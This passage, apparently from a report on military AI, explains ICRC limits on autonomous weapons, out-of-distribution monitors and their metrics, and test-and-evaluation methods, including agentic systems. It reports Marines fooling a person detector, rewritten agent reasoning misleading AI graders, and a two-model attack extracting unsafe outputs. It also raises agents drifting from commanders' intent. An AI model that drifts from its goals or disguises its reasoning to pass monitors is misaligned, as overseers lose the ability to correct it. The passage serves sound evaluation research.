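The assumption of a constant rate fails for returning residents. If 24 people return each day, the average is one an hour, but they may all come between eight and ten in the morning, after the shelling stops. During those two hours the rate is 12 an hour, and the chance of at least one entry in ten minutes is 86%. A planner who used the daily average would estimate 15%.

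People also travel together. If the same number of people arrive in families of four, the chance that anyone enters within ten minutes falls to about 4%, but each entry puts four people at risk. The attack can also change the arrival rate, since the first explosion may frighten some people away and bring others to help the wounded.

### What the Red Cross would limit

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. All others could attack only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, and only within limits on duration, area and scale. They could be used only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to intervene or switch them off in time. The ICRC repeated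 its call for the two prohibitions in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

According to the ICRC, as reported in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), an autonomous weapon compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, with a target profile that people defined in advance. The profile describes only the object to attack, so limits on place and time are needed to account for what it leaves out, such as nearby civilians.

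By Kokhanovskyy's account, the Chasiv Yar test would have broken the ban on attacking people. The truck is less clear-cut, because the weapon would have targeted the vehicle, even if it killed the driver. But civilians drive trucks too, so a rule allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature would probably forbid attacking it. The propane tank at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not military by nature either, and civilians were nearby.

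The ban on attacking people is the most open to dispute of these proposals. Even in a trench with only enemy soldiers, it would protect combatants whom the law otherwise allows an army to kill. In its favour, autonomous weapons would not need to recognise surrender during an attack. But the ban would not protect civilians standing beside a tank, so the limits on where and when weapons operate would still be necessary.

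The ICRC's proposals do not set a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. A single limit would probably work badly because civilians enter some areas far more often than others. To keep the chance of a civilian entering below 1%, a weapon could operate for only about 36 seconds after the last check where one civilian enters every hour on average, but for about an hour and 40 minutes where one enters every week. A ten-minute limit would therefore be too long for the first area and stricter than necessary for the second. Commanders could set a different limit for each mission, but they would need to estimate how often civilians enter, and in a war zone that estimate might be little more than a guess.

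Continuous supervision would reduce the dependence on that guess. If an operator can see the area and call the drones back, the guess only has to hold until the operator next looks at the screen. The operator still has to notice the civilian in time, and the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly had no link that would have let anyone do so. Where jamming makes a link impossible, protecting civilians depends more on the limits on place and time.

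### Whether the weapon has to distinguish

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the law has never required a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians. A bomb cannot, and the duty falls on the person who drops it. On this view, a commander who has good reason to believe that a trench holds only enemy soldiers may send drones into it for ten minutes, just as the commander might shell it for that long. The drones might do less harm, because they attack only what they detect, while shells also land where nobody is standing.

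This argument seems right about who bears the duty, but it supports fewer missions than it may appear to. The Protocol classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. A trench or a piece of land such as a mountain pass can be such an objective. A square of countryside where drones look for anything that moves is much harder to describe that way, particularly if it includes a village. The commander's knowledge also goes out of date during the mission, so a longer search needs either better grounds at the start or someone who keeps checking.

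A weapon can be predictable in two senses. The first is that people can foresee how its software will respond to a given input. A model that keeps learning in the field would be hard to predict in this sense, which is close to Lundgren and Wood's worry about weapons whose programs change after testing. The second is that people can foresee whom the weapon will hit. A drone that attacks every person it sees is highly predictable in the first sense, but whom it kills depends entirely on who is there. The ICRC's proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects, so showing in a laboratory that the software always responds in the same way would not be enough to satisfy it.

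### The November negotiations and the problem of checking

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states favoured a binding treaty. American and Russian negotiators had weakened the draft UN rules two months earlier. The conference decides by consensus, and according to LB.ua, Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules. States instead gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

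Limits on time and area would also be hard to enforce. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations difficult to prove and easy to deny. The Chasiv Yar test supports this, since even its supplier relies on an inspection afterwards. The Zaporizhzhia attack left more evidence, partly because some drones failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the computer. States could require the launching unit to keep a copy of the boundaries, time limit and target profile it loaded into each weapon. An investigator could then compare these with the place and time of a death, if the unit handed over the file.

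## Detecting inputs a system was not trained on

Limiting where and when a weapon operates reduces the chance that it meets something its makers did not plan for, but cannot eliminate it. Engineers therefore also try to build software that detects when an input is unlike its training data. Any method of doing this is called out-of-distribution detection. Open-set recognition is a narrower task in which the software must correctly label objects from the classes it was trained on and reject everything else. In both, a monitor calculates a familiarity score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The system releases its label only if the score is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, which may mean referring the input to a person or holding fire.

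### How a monitor scores familiarity

The simplest monitor uses the model's highest softmax probability as the score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, explains that this relies on unknown objects getting low probabilities. The assumption often fails because there are so many kinds of unknown object that some get high probabilities, like the school bus that was classified as a truck with 93% probability.

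An energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax throws away. For raw scores s₁ to sₙ, one for each class, it is

F = ln(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Researchers call −F the energy, so a familiar input should have low energy. For the bus, with raw scores of 1, 4 and 0.5, F is 4.1. If every raw score were 10 lower, F would be −5.9, but the softmax probability would still be 93%. A threshold at zero would accept the first input and reject the second. Energy therefore helps only if unfamiliar objects get low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure.

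Other monitors measure how far a new image lies from the training images. They compare features, the numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces just before the network scores the classes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearest-neighbour method. The network turns each radar image into 256 features, which the method scales to a standard length and treats as a point in space. The method measures the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour and sets a threshold that only 1% of these distances exceed. The monitor flags a new image if its nearest neighbour is further away than the threshold.

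A related method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of each class, adjusted for how widely the class spreads. Other methods estimate how densely the training images fill each part of the feature space. All these methods depend on which features the network has learned. If windows never helped it tell tanks, trucks and artillery apart, it may have no feature for windows, and the bus's features may be close to those of the trucks.

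Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on inputs like the training examples, but they can disagree more on other inputs. Suppose one network gives an object a 90% chance of being a tank, another gives 90% for a truck and a third gives 90% for artillery, with 5% for each of the other two classes. Each network gives one class a high probability, but the average for every class is 33%, so a system that requires a high average probability would reject the object.

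Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting points. Their accuracy ranged from 88% to 97% on new images like the training ones, but from 10.5% to 95.6% on real images from a much steeper angle. Some of the networks must therefore have disagreed about most of the steeper-angle images. The researchers did not test whether such disagreement could be used to detect unfamiliar images. This method would miss errors that the networks share, for example if all of them had learned to recognise the grass behind a vehicle. Running several networks also takes more computing power than a small drone may have.

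Outlier exposure adds examples of unknown objects to the training data. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a classifier at the Air Force Research Laboratory to minimise

error on known vehicles + 0.5 × error on outliers

where the correct answer for an outlier is the same probability for every class. With seven classes, that is 14% each. The outliers were about 100,000 radar images, mostly of ships, and none showed the vehicles in the test.

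Good outliers are hard to collect. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) argues that large collections of real outliers inevitably overlap with the known data. If the outliers include some tanks, training makes the model less confident in identifying tanks. On a large set of photographs, outlier exposure did worse than the paper's own method, which does not need real outliers.

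### AUROC, FPR95 and the number of alarms

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the monitor accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar vehicles score 9, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 2. The familiar vehicle scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so AUROC is about 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

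FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts at a single threshold, the one where it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The name stands for "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", where a "positive" is an input accepted as familiar, not an alarm.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 detections, of which 20 are of unfamiliar objects, and its monitor has an FPR95 of 20%.

| Detections | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
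|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The monitor raises 65 alarms, about three-quarters of them false. It catches 16 unfamiliar objects and misses four. It is still useful because unfamiliar objects make up 2% of all detections but only 0.4% of those it accepts.

Published tests can hide this. *ProtoGCD* (2025), for example, uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. With 500 of each, the same monitor would raise 425 alarms and 94% of them would be right, although its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same. *An open-set hybrid CNN-TCN network for human action recognition*, which deals with people working near robots, reports both AUROC and a measure that reflects how many alarms are right. As the number of unknown actions rose from 10 to 30, AUROC fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, but the other measure fell from 81.2%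 to 70.1%.

A higher share of correct alarms does not always make a system safer, either. Suppose engineers loosen the threshold until the monitor accepts 99% of familiar objects and half of the unfamiliar ones. It now raises about 20 alarms, half of them correct, which the operators will probably prefer. But it also accepts ten unfamiliar objects instead of four.

AUROC and FPR95 cover only objects that the system detected. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that they therefore cannot show when a detector missed an unknown object. For example, a drone trained only to find propane tanks may not detect a student standing beside one, and the monitor then has no detection to score.

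### Tests on radar and satellite images

In Inkawhich's radar tests, seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types were known and three were unknown. With 25 training images per known type, outlier exposure helped little with the harder problem of detecting unknown vehicles, raising AUROC from 81.7% to 84.0%. On images of random noise, it raised AUROC from 21.3% to 99.5%. An AUROC below 50% means that the ordinary classifier, trained without outlier exposure, was usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles.

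Inkawhich also found that rejecting unknown vehicles conflicted with recognising known ones from a new angle. The classifier was trained on images at 17° and gave low scores both to unknown vehicles and to known vehicles at 30°. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the unknown vehicles would therefore also reject most of the known ones at 30°.

Rainey and colleagues, who work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, asked whether images unfamiliar to a network are also the ones it gets wrong. They trained the networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, adding heavy random noise because it greatly improved accuracy on real images. The table gives the range across the four networks they studied most closely.

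| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, at about 30° (two types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No correct label |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct label |

The monitor flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks labelled the clean ones more accurately. At 30°, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method is a poor guide to whether a network can do its task.

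The flags did give some indication of whether the network had classified an image correctly. On real images at similar angles, the least accurate of the four networks correctly classified about 76% of the images that the monitor accepted and 52% of those it flagged. But the monitor also accepted about 223 of the network's 417 errors, so an officer who assumed that accepted images were classified correctly would have trusted more than half of the mistakes. The perfect scores in the last two rows offer little reassurance, because a targeting system is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar lorry than a photograph of a household object.

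Overhead photographs present a similar difficulty. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on satellite images of 94 classes of scene and object and treated another 95 as unknown. Simple thresholds on softmax probabilities or raw scores did about as well as more elaborate methods. Average performance fell by about 20–30% when the images came from different angles, heights or resolutions, and by 30–40% when the type of sensor changed. The monitors often flagged known classes as unknown. An army that moved such a system to a new sensor might therefore get many false alarms.

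Shaya's proposed separate check on the radar's angle would need a strict cut-off. When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle, the network recognised 68.6% of vehicles from types whose nearest training images were 15° away, and 28.7% of those from types whose nearest were 30° away. If only images with gaps of more than 15° went to an analyst, the system would still release many wrong labels.

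### Calibration on known and unknown classes

Calibration is meant to make a system's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax step. Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the model's confidence that the bus is a truck falls from 93% to 72%, but the ranking of the classes stays the same, so the model still labels the bus a truck. The method also needs labelled images from the conditions of use. The Air Force would have had to collect such images from its overhead sensor before it could correct the 90% confidence of its missile-finding program.

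A model can be well calibrated on known classes and badly overconfident on unknown ones. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* describes a sensor that uses optical fibre to recognise activities such as walking and digging. On known activities, its model was right 99.9% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average. On unknown activities, its average confidence was 84.5%. It labelled nearly all climbing as walking, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

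Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep an error rate below a chosen level, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. In a simulation of the fibre sensor, a conformal threshold kept the rate of false intruder alarms close to the chosen level for known harmless events. For unknown harmless events, which the guarantee did not cover, the rate was between 42% and 64%. In targeting, a similar guarantee about civilian vehicles would cover only the vehicle models in the calibration data.

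### Which unknowns the tester chose

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor on US Army infrared images of 11 vehicle types. One network estimates the probability that an image belongs to each known class, and a second scores how well the image fits each class. The system multiplies the two values for each class and rejects the image if the highest product is below a threshold the user chooses.

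AUROC was 90% when there were seven known types and the unknowns were a pickup, an SUV, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. It was 79% when the known types were five tracked vehicles and the unknowns were all wheeled, meaning the method put about one in five pairs of known and unknown vehicles in the wrong order. When the wheeled vehicles were known and the tracked ones unknown, it was 87%. A rival method, which thresholds the confidence of a carefully trained classifier, scored 53% with wheeled unknowns and 80% with tracked ones. Someone who saw only the 80% might buy a monitor that does little better than chance on wheeled vehicles, which include most civilian traffic.

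A radar test in *GEPC* (2026) reverses the task by treating empty sea as familiar and any patch with a ship in it as unfamiliar. A good score is evidence that the method can find ships, but it gives little evidence of whether the method can tell an unfamiliar ferry from the warships in a training set.

Unknown objects that closely resemble known ones are probably the most dangerous. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reports that methods which put a threshold on a single score widely accept such objects with high confidence. Its tests include types of aircraft. A more powerful network is not a reliable remedy and can make the problem worse. Cuellar and colleagues saw a similar effect when switching networks raised accuracy on known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8% but cut AUROC from 90% to 82%. Instead of relying on a single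 score, Chen and colleagues require separate evidence for each class before accepting its label, and they report substantially fewer false acceptances.

No detection method is a safe default, because the best one can change with the network. In *Open Horizons* (2025), the energy score had the highest AUROC of four methods on ResNet-50, an older network, at 65%, while the nearest-neighbour score had 53%. On CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, the nearest-neighbour score was highest at 88%, narrowly ahead of the others. Engineers therefore need to retest a monitor when they replace the model it was used with.

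### Familiar images with a changed meaning

A monitor compares an input with the training data, so it can detect a change in the inputs, P(X), but not a pure concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input has changed since someone labelled the data. Such a shift was behind the Minab strike, where the target record stayed the same after the building became a school.

The monitor has the same weakness when the targets are people. If the training images include soldiers lying in a ditch, all marked as combatants, an unconscious soldier in a ditch may get a high familiarity score. That score would be accurate, because the training data did contain similar images. A man who pretends to surrender may also get a high score. To catch these cases, a system needs further evidence, such as up-to-date records or longer video. Raising the monitor's threshold would mostly produce more false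 alarms.

Flagging a familiar object as unfamiliar is less dangerous than missing an unfamiliar one, but it is more common in the radar tests. Snow or a new camera can cause this error by changing how an image looks without changing what it shows. If operators see many alarms on vehicles they can plainly recognise, they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond to it. A program that only recommends targets can withhold its label and send the image to an analyst. In the earlier example, 65 referrals at 30 seconds each would take about 33 minutes. The analyst needs more information than the image, because an object missing from the training data may also be hard for a person to recognise. Hiding the model's guess until the analyst has looked would probably help, since seeing "truck, 93%" next to a warning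 encourages the analyst to agree.

A weapon without an operator has to hold fire or break off, and the alarm must come early enough for it to do so. Holding fire also has a price. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every unfamiliar object is a wrong target and every familiar one a right target. Let W be the cost of attacking a wrong target and M the cost of sparing a right one. Holding fire is then the better choice if the probability of a wrong target is greater than

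M / (M + W)

If W is nine times M, this limit is 10%. About 25% of the flagged objects in the example are unfamiliar, so the weapon should spare all 65, including 49 real targets. If the weapon instead defends a crew against missiles, and failing to fire is three times as bad as firing at the wrong object, the limit rises to 75% and the crew should fire at flagged objects as well. The alarm would then not change the decision, although it might still prompt the crew to look for other evidence if they have time.

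A commander is not entirely free to decide how a weapon should handle doubt, because the law requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that holds fire when it detects an unfamiliar input. A tank crew could paint their tank in a pattern that no training image contains, rather than using camouflage to hide it.

Commanders can also respond to the overall alarm rate. In the example, the monitor flags 6.5% of detections. If the unit moved to a region where 60% of the objects were unfamiliar, the same monitor would flag 50%, and people could notice the change without having to judge individual images correctly. That would be a good reason to suspend the system and check a sample of its labels by hand. It would not prove that the labels were wrong. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, one network correctly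 labelled 91% of the clean simulated images even though the monitor had flagged 92% of them.

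## What a test campaign can show

Even when a system has a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, armed forces still have to decide whether the whole system works and suits its purpose. They base that decision on trials and analysis, known as test and evaluation (T&E). A test campaign usually moves from a written requirement to a list of scenarios, then to simulation and live trials. It may include an opposing force that can act as it likes, and testing may continue after the system enters service. Some of these stages can only find problems that somebody already suspected, while others can also reveal unexpected ones.

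### From a requirement to a list of scenarios

A requirement that a system label 90% of objects correctly has no definite meaning until someone specifies how often each kind of object occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes the program, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86% and fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers would have reached that figure if they had weighted their results by that ratio.

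Wiesbrock, an engineer at a Berlin company, therefore wants each condition to appear in the test cases as often as it occurs where the system will be used. He demonstrates his method on automatic trains, and a railway can count how many mornings are foggy. An army has to guess where it will fight next and what the enemy will do there.

The requirement may also measure the wrong thing. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a model that recognises more tanks may still not help a unit avoid hitting lorries.

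The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes how US testers should assemble data for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They need an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data, and they must keep it from the developers. It should include samples unlike the training data and grow over time. Independent testers may well include conditions the developers overlooked, such as snow. But the manual also tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, which mostly contain what planners already expect of a war.

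### Generated scenarios and simulation

Software can generate further scenarios by combining conditions that people have listed. For ten conditions with four possible values each, combinatorial testing selects a few dozen of the million or so combinations, so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Testers might find that a detector fails on vehicles with open hatches in fog, even if nobody suspected that pair. The method relies on most faults requiring only a few conditions at once, and it cannot add conditions that people left off the list. Wiesbrock adds that the results are not a valid measure of field accuracy without data on how often the combinations occur.

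A simulation can also reveal consequences that its programmers did not foresee. Suppose they enter the speed of two drones and a rule that each attacks the nearest target. The simulation will show that both drones could dive at the same truck and leave a rocket launcher untouched, which the programmers may not have considered. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a form of testing in which the computer keeps generating harder scenarios to stress the AI and can explore far more cases than people could examine.

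However, the computer needs a way to score each run. Akay and colleagues assume that people can design acceptable measures for most ethical principles, such as limiting harm to civilians, and leave the rest for the commander to judge. A simulation could therefore produce an unlawful attack without counting it as a failure. Their method also gives casualties less weight when they are high in every scenario, because they then do not help to tell the options apart. This makes sense for a commander who must choose one option, but a tester also needs to know whether all of them are unacceptable.

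Simulated results can also be better than real ones, as in the radar tests by Rainey and colleagues. Testers who used only simulated images, however many, would have missed the loss of accuracy on real ones. To measure the gap, testers have to repeat some of the simulated scenarios with real sensors and compare the results. The Pentagon's manual calls for a mixture of live, virtual and constructive testing, meaning real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. Comparisons between simulated and real results cover only the scenarios that testers repeat, and the scenarios most dangerous to people are the hardest to stage.

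### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. In one method from MIT, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first name the losses to avoid, such as the death of a friendly pilot. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do so.

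Analysts studying Patriot could have asked how a crew might fire at a friendly aircraft. A good diagram would have shown that the computer's label and the crew's check depended on the same transponder. Analysts could have found this weakness without imagining a power failure in a Tornado jet.

Hazard analysis is better suited than the other two methods to finding a missing input or category, because analysts ask what a controller needs to know, while scenario generators and simulators start with the inputs programmers gave them. But it depends on an accurate diagram. If analysts had shared some officers' apparent belief that Maven checked for outdated records, their diagram would not have shown the weakness that contributed to the Minab strike. The method also produces no failure rate, so its main use in a campaign is to suggest what to simulate and try out.

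### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a system completes 300 live trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%.

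Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. To be 99% confident of meeting that target, testers need between 10,000 and 100,000 demands. The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about 46,000. An army can run that many images through a classifier but can hardly stage that many attacks.

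Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If a team flies 30 attacks on each of ten days, and each day's weather determines all of that day's results, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. If no attack fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 26% at 95% confidence.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations that the trials came from. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines reliability as the chance of failing on a demand drawn at random from an "operational profile", the mix of demands in actual use. Suppose 5% of situations in the field are of a kind that the trials never included, and the system fails in half of them, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the system fails in 1% of the other situations,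 the total is almost 3.5%. Ten times as many trials of the old kind would lower the bound to 0.1%, but the unfamiliar situations would still add 2.5 points to the failure rate.

Three hundred trials would have been enough if testers had drawn them at random from the field. They would have expected about 15 unfamiliar cases and seven or eight failures, and the chance of seeing no unfamiliar case would have been about one in five million. However, testers cannot sample at random from a war that has not started, and a larger sample would not solve that problem.

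### DASH-2 and the missing weather

Trials with experienced operators can expose a missing input even if nobody designed the trial to look for it. In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH-2, in which six companies and one military team built software to match weapons and aircraft to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people using traditional methods produced three in about 16 minutes, a difference of about 400 times in plans per minute.

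In an Air Force experiment, AI software produced some plans that would not have worked, such as using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the experiment, gave that example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software may have had no weather input, or no rule connecting cloud with infrared guidance. More trials in clear weather would not have revealed either fault. Claude said two weeks was too little time for developers to build in all the checks, and that a person would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

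The volume of plans makes this review difficult. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were 70% valid and would have been more than 90% valid after one change to the algorithm. If 30% of 6,000 solutions were invalid, an officer would have 1,800 invalid solutions to find, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours.

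The same official account describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which sounds better than the general's remarks. Both could be right, because people also make bad plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, DASH-3, 48% of people's plans were viable, compared with 97% of the best AI tool's.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why this comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put them under stress. The 97% figure comes from the best of several tools, and that tool's developers had converted all the briefing documents into a form it could use. DASH-3 is some evidence that software can solve a new problem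 when it has the relevant facts in a clean format, but weaker evidence that it would detect that an important fact, such as the weather, was missing.

### Free play by an opposing force

In a scripted trial, the people who play the enemy follow the testers' plan, while in free play they can do anything that helps them win. Phil Root, who managed DARPA's Squad X programme (DARPA, 2019), described a free-play trial to the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes his account from Scharre's book.

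Eight Marines spent six days walking in front of a sensor to provide training data for software that detects people. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a small fir tree he was carrying.

Free play can expose a weakness like this because people who want to win invent the surprises. Testing on more footage of walking Marines would not have revealed it, and a test designer probably would not have thought to include somersaults. These Marines had an advantage over a real enemy because they had supplied the training data and could guess what it lacked, but they had only one day.

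The result does not mean that the detector would miss everyone in the field. The Marines were looking for its weaknesses, and some of them worked in pairs, so their eight successes are not independent trials. Free play is a good way to find kinds of failure, but it does not show how often they will occur. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the trial did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

The failures found in free play depend on the players' goals. Players who win by staying hidden will expose missed detections. To find false alarms, testers would also need people to play farmers carrying long tools or families running from an explosion. These players have no reason to outwit the software, so their behaviour depends more on what the organisers know about civilians in that place.

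### Eight assumptions and agentic AI

Most test methods rely on the system in the field being the same as the one tested. This is harder to ensure with agentic AI, software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and sources, and may retain information from earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use such software to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing", but its 2024 manual, as issued, does not apply to generative AI because test procedures for that technology were not yet mature.

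*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) extracts 240 test practices from documents written mainly by American, British and NATO bodies. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that agentic systems weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How agentic systems weaken it | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|
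| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The system invents new sequences of actions | Approve one defined role, examine each step and block forbidden actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The system chooses its own sources | Record where each input came from |
| The system's connections are fixed | It gains tools or other agents after approval | Reopen approval when they change |
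| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Small differences grow from step to step | Repeat runs and measure the variation |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Stored memories change its behaviour | Monitor it and set conditions for retesting |
| The objective stays fixed | The system changes its priorities | Monitor such changes and trace their causes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents influence one another through free text | Test the whole group and inject faults |
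| A person can supervise | Speed and complexity leave less time to understand and intervene | Not assessed |

One example shows why sampling by class can fail. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes, an hour before the main attack, to move the unit protecting that attack. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class might check only the harmless move.

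The fourth assumption matters for the 3/n bound because the bound requires independent trials of a stable process. An agent that remembers earlier runs does not meet this requirement. Even without memory, results can vary widely between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that in seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

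They conclude that nobody can currently support a broad claim such as "this agent behaves acceptably in command". Testers may be able to support narrower claims if the methods improve. For example, they might show that an agent works in one advisory role under stated conditions, with results that vary within a measured range. Testers would have to judge the steps the agent took as well as its final answer. Language models could help grade long records of these steps, but they are easy to mislead. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

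A separate program can limit other risks while the system runs. For example, it could block any strike order that lacks a commander's authorisation, without anyone having to list everything else the agent might do. Such a program protects only against actions that someone thought to forbid.

Where testers cannot produce evidence, Richard and colleagues propose to manage the remaining uncertainty by setting conditions under which an approval expires and making a named authority responsible for it. For example, testers cannot reliably distinguish sensible adaptation from drift away from the commander's intent, because the two can produce the same output. Expiry conditions help only if commanders respect them, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike.

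The paper includes no tests of a command system, so its case rests mostly on reasoning about published methods. Some outside evidence supports it. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied in less than 3% of attempts. But that experiment tested deliberate misuse, not a military staff using agents as intended. The paper also excludes rule-based systems and ordinary classifiers, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to Patriot or to Maven's image recognition. Its largest gap is that it does not assess human supervision, which it identifies as an assumption under strain. Supervision is the main protection against a wrong attack when software only recommends targets.

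### Monitoring after fielding

Only monitoring in service samples the situations of the actual war. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes to track how often each class of situation occurs and update the estimated risk. In the simplest case, a class that makes up a share s of all situations, and in which the system has passed t tests without failure, adds this much to the failure rate:

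s / (t + 2)

Suppose 95% of situations involve dry roads, on which the system has passed 300 tests, and 5% involve snow, where it is untested and assumed to fail half the time. Dry roads contribute 0.3 percentage points to the estimated failure rate and snow contributes 2.5, for a total of 2.8%. Thirty clean tests in snow would cut the total to about 0.5%, while 30 more on dry roads would change almost nothing. If the fighting moved north after those snow tests and half of all situations involved snow, the estimate would rise to 1.7%, and the army should test more in snow.

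The formula gives an untested class a 50% failure rate because it starts by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely. That figure is a cautious starting point, not a measurement. The formula also leaves out any class that nobody has defined, though alarms on unfamiliar inputs may prompt someone to define it.

Monitoring can cover changes in the system as well as in its surroundings. As one option, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, feeding it samples of live inputs and comparing its behaviour with that of the system in use. They warn that a monitor which keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may miss a slow decline, so it also needs a fixed reference. A frozen copy would not reveal errors that both versions make, such as accepting the same outdated target record.

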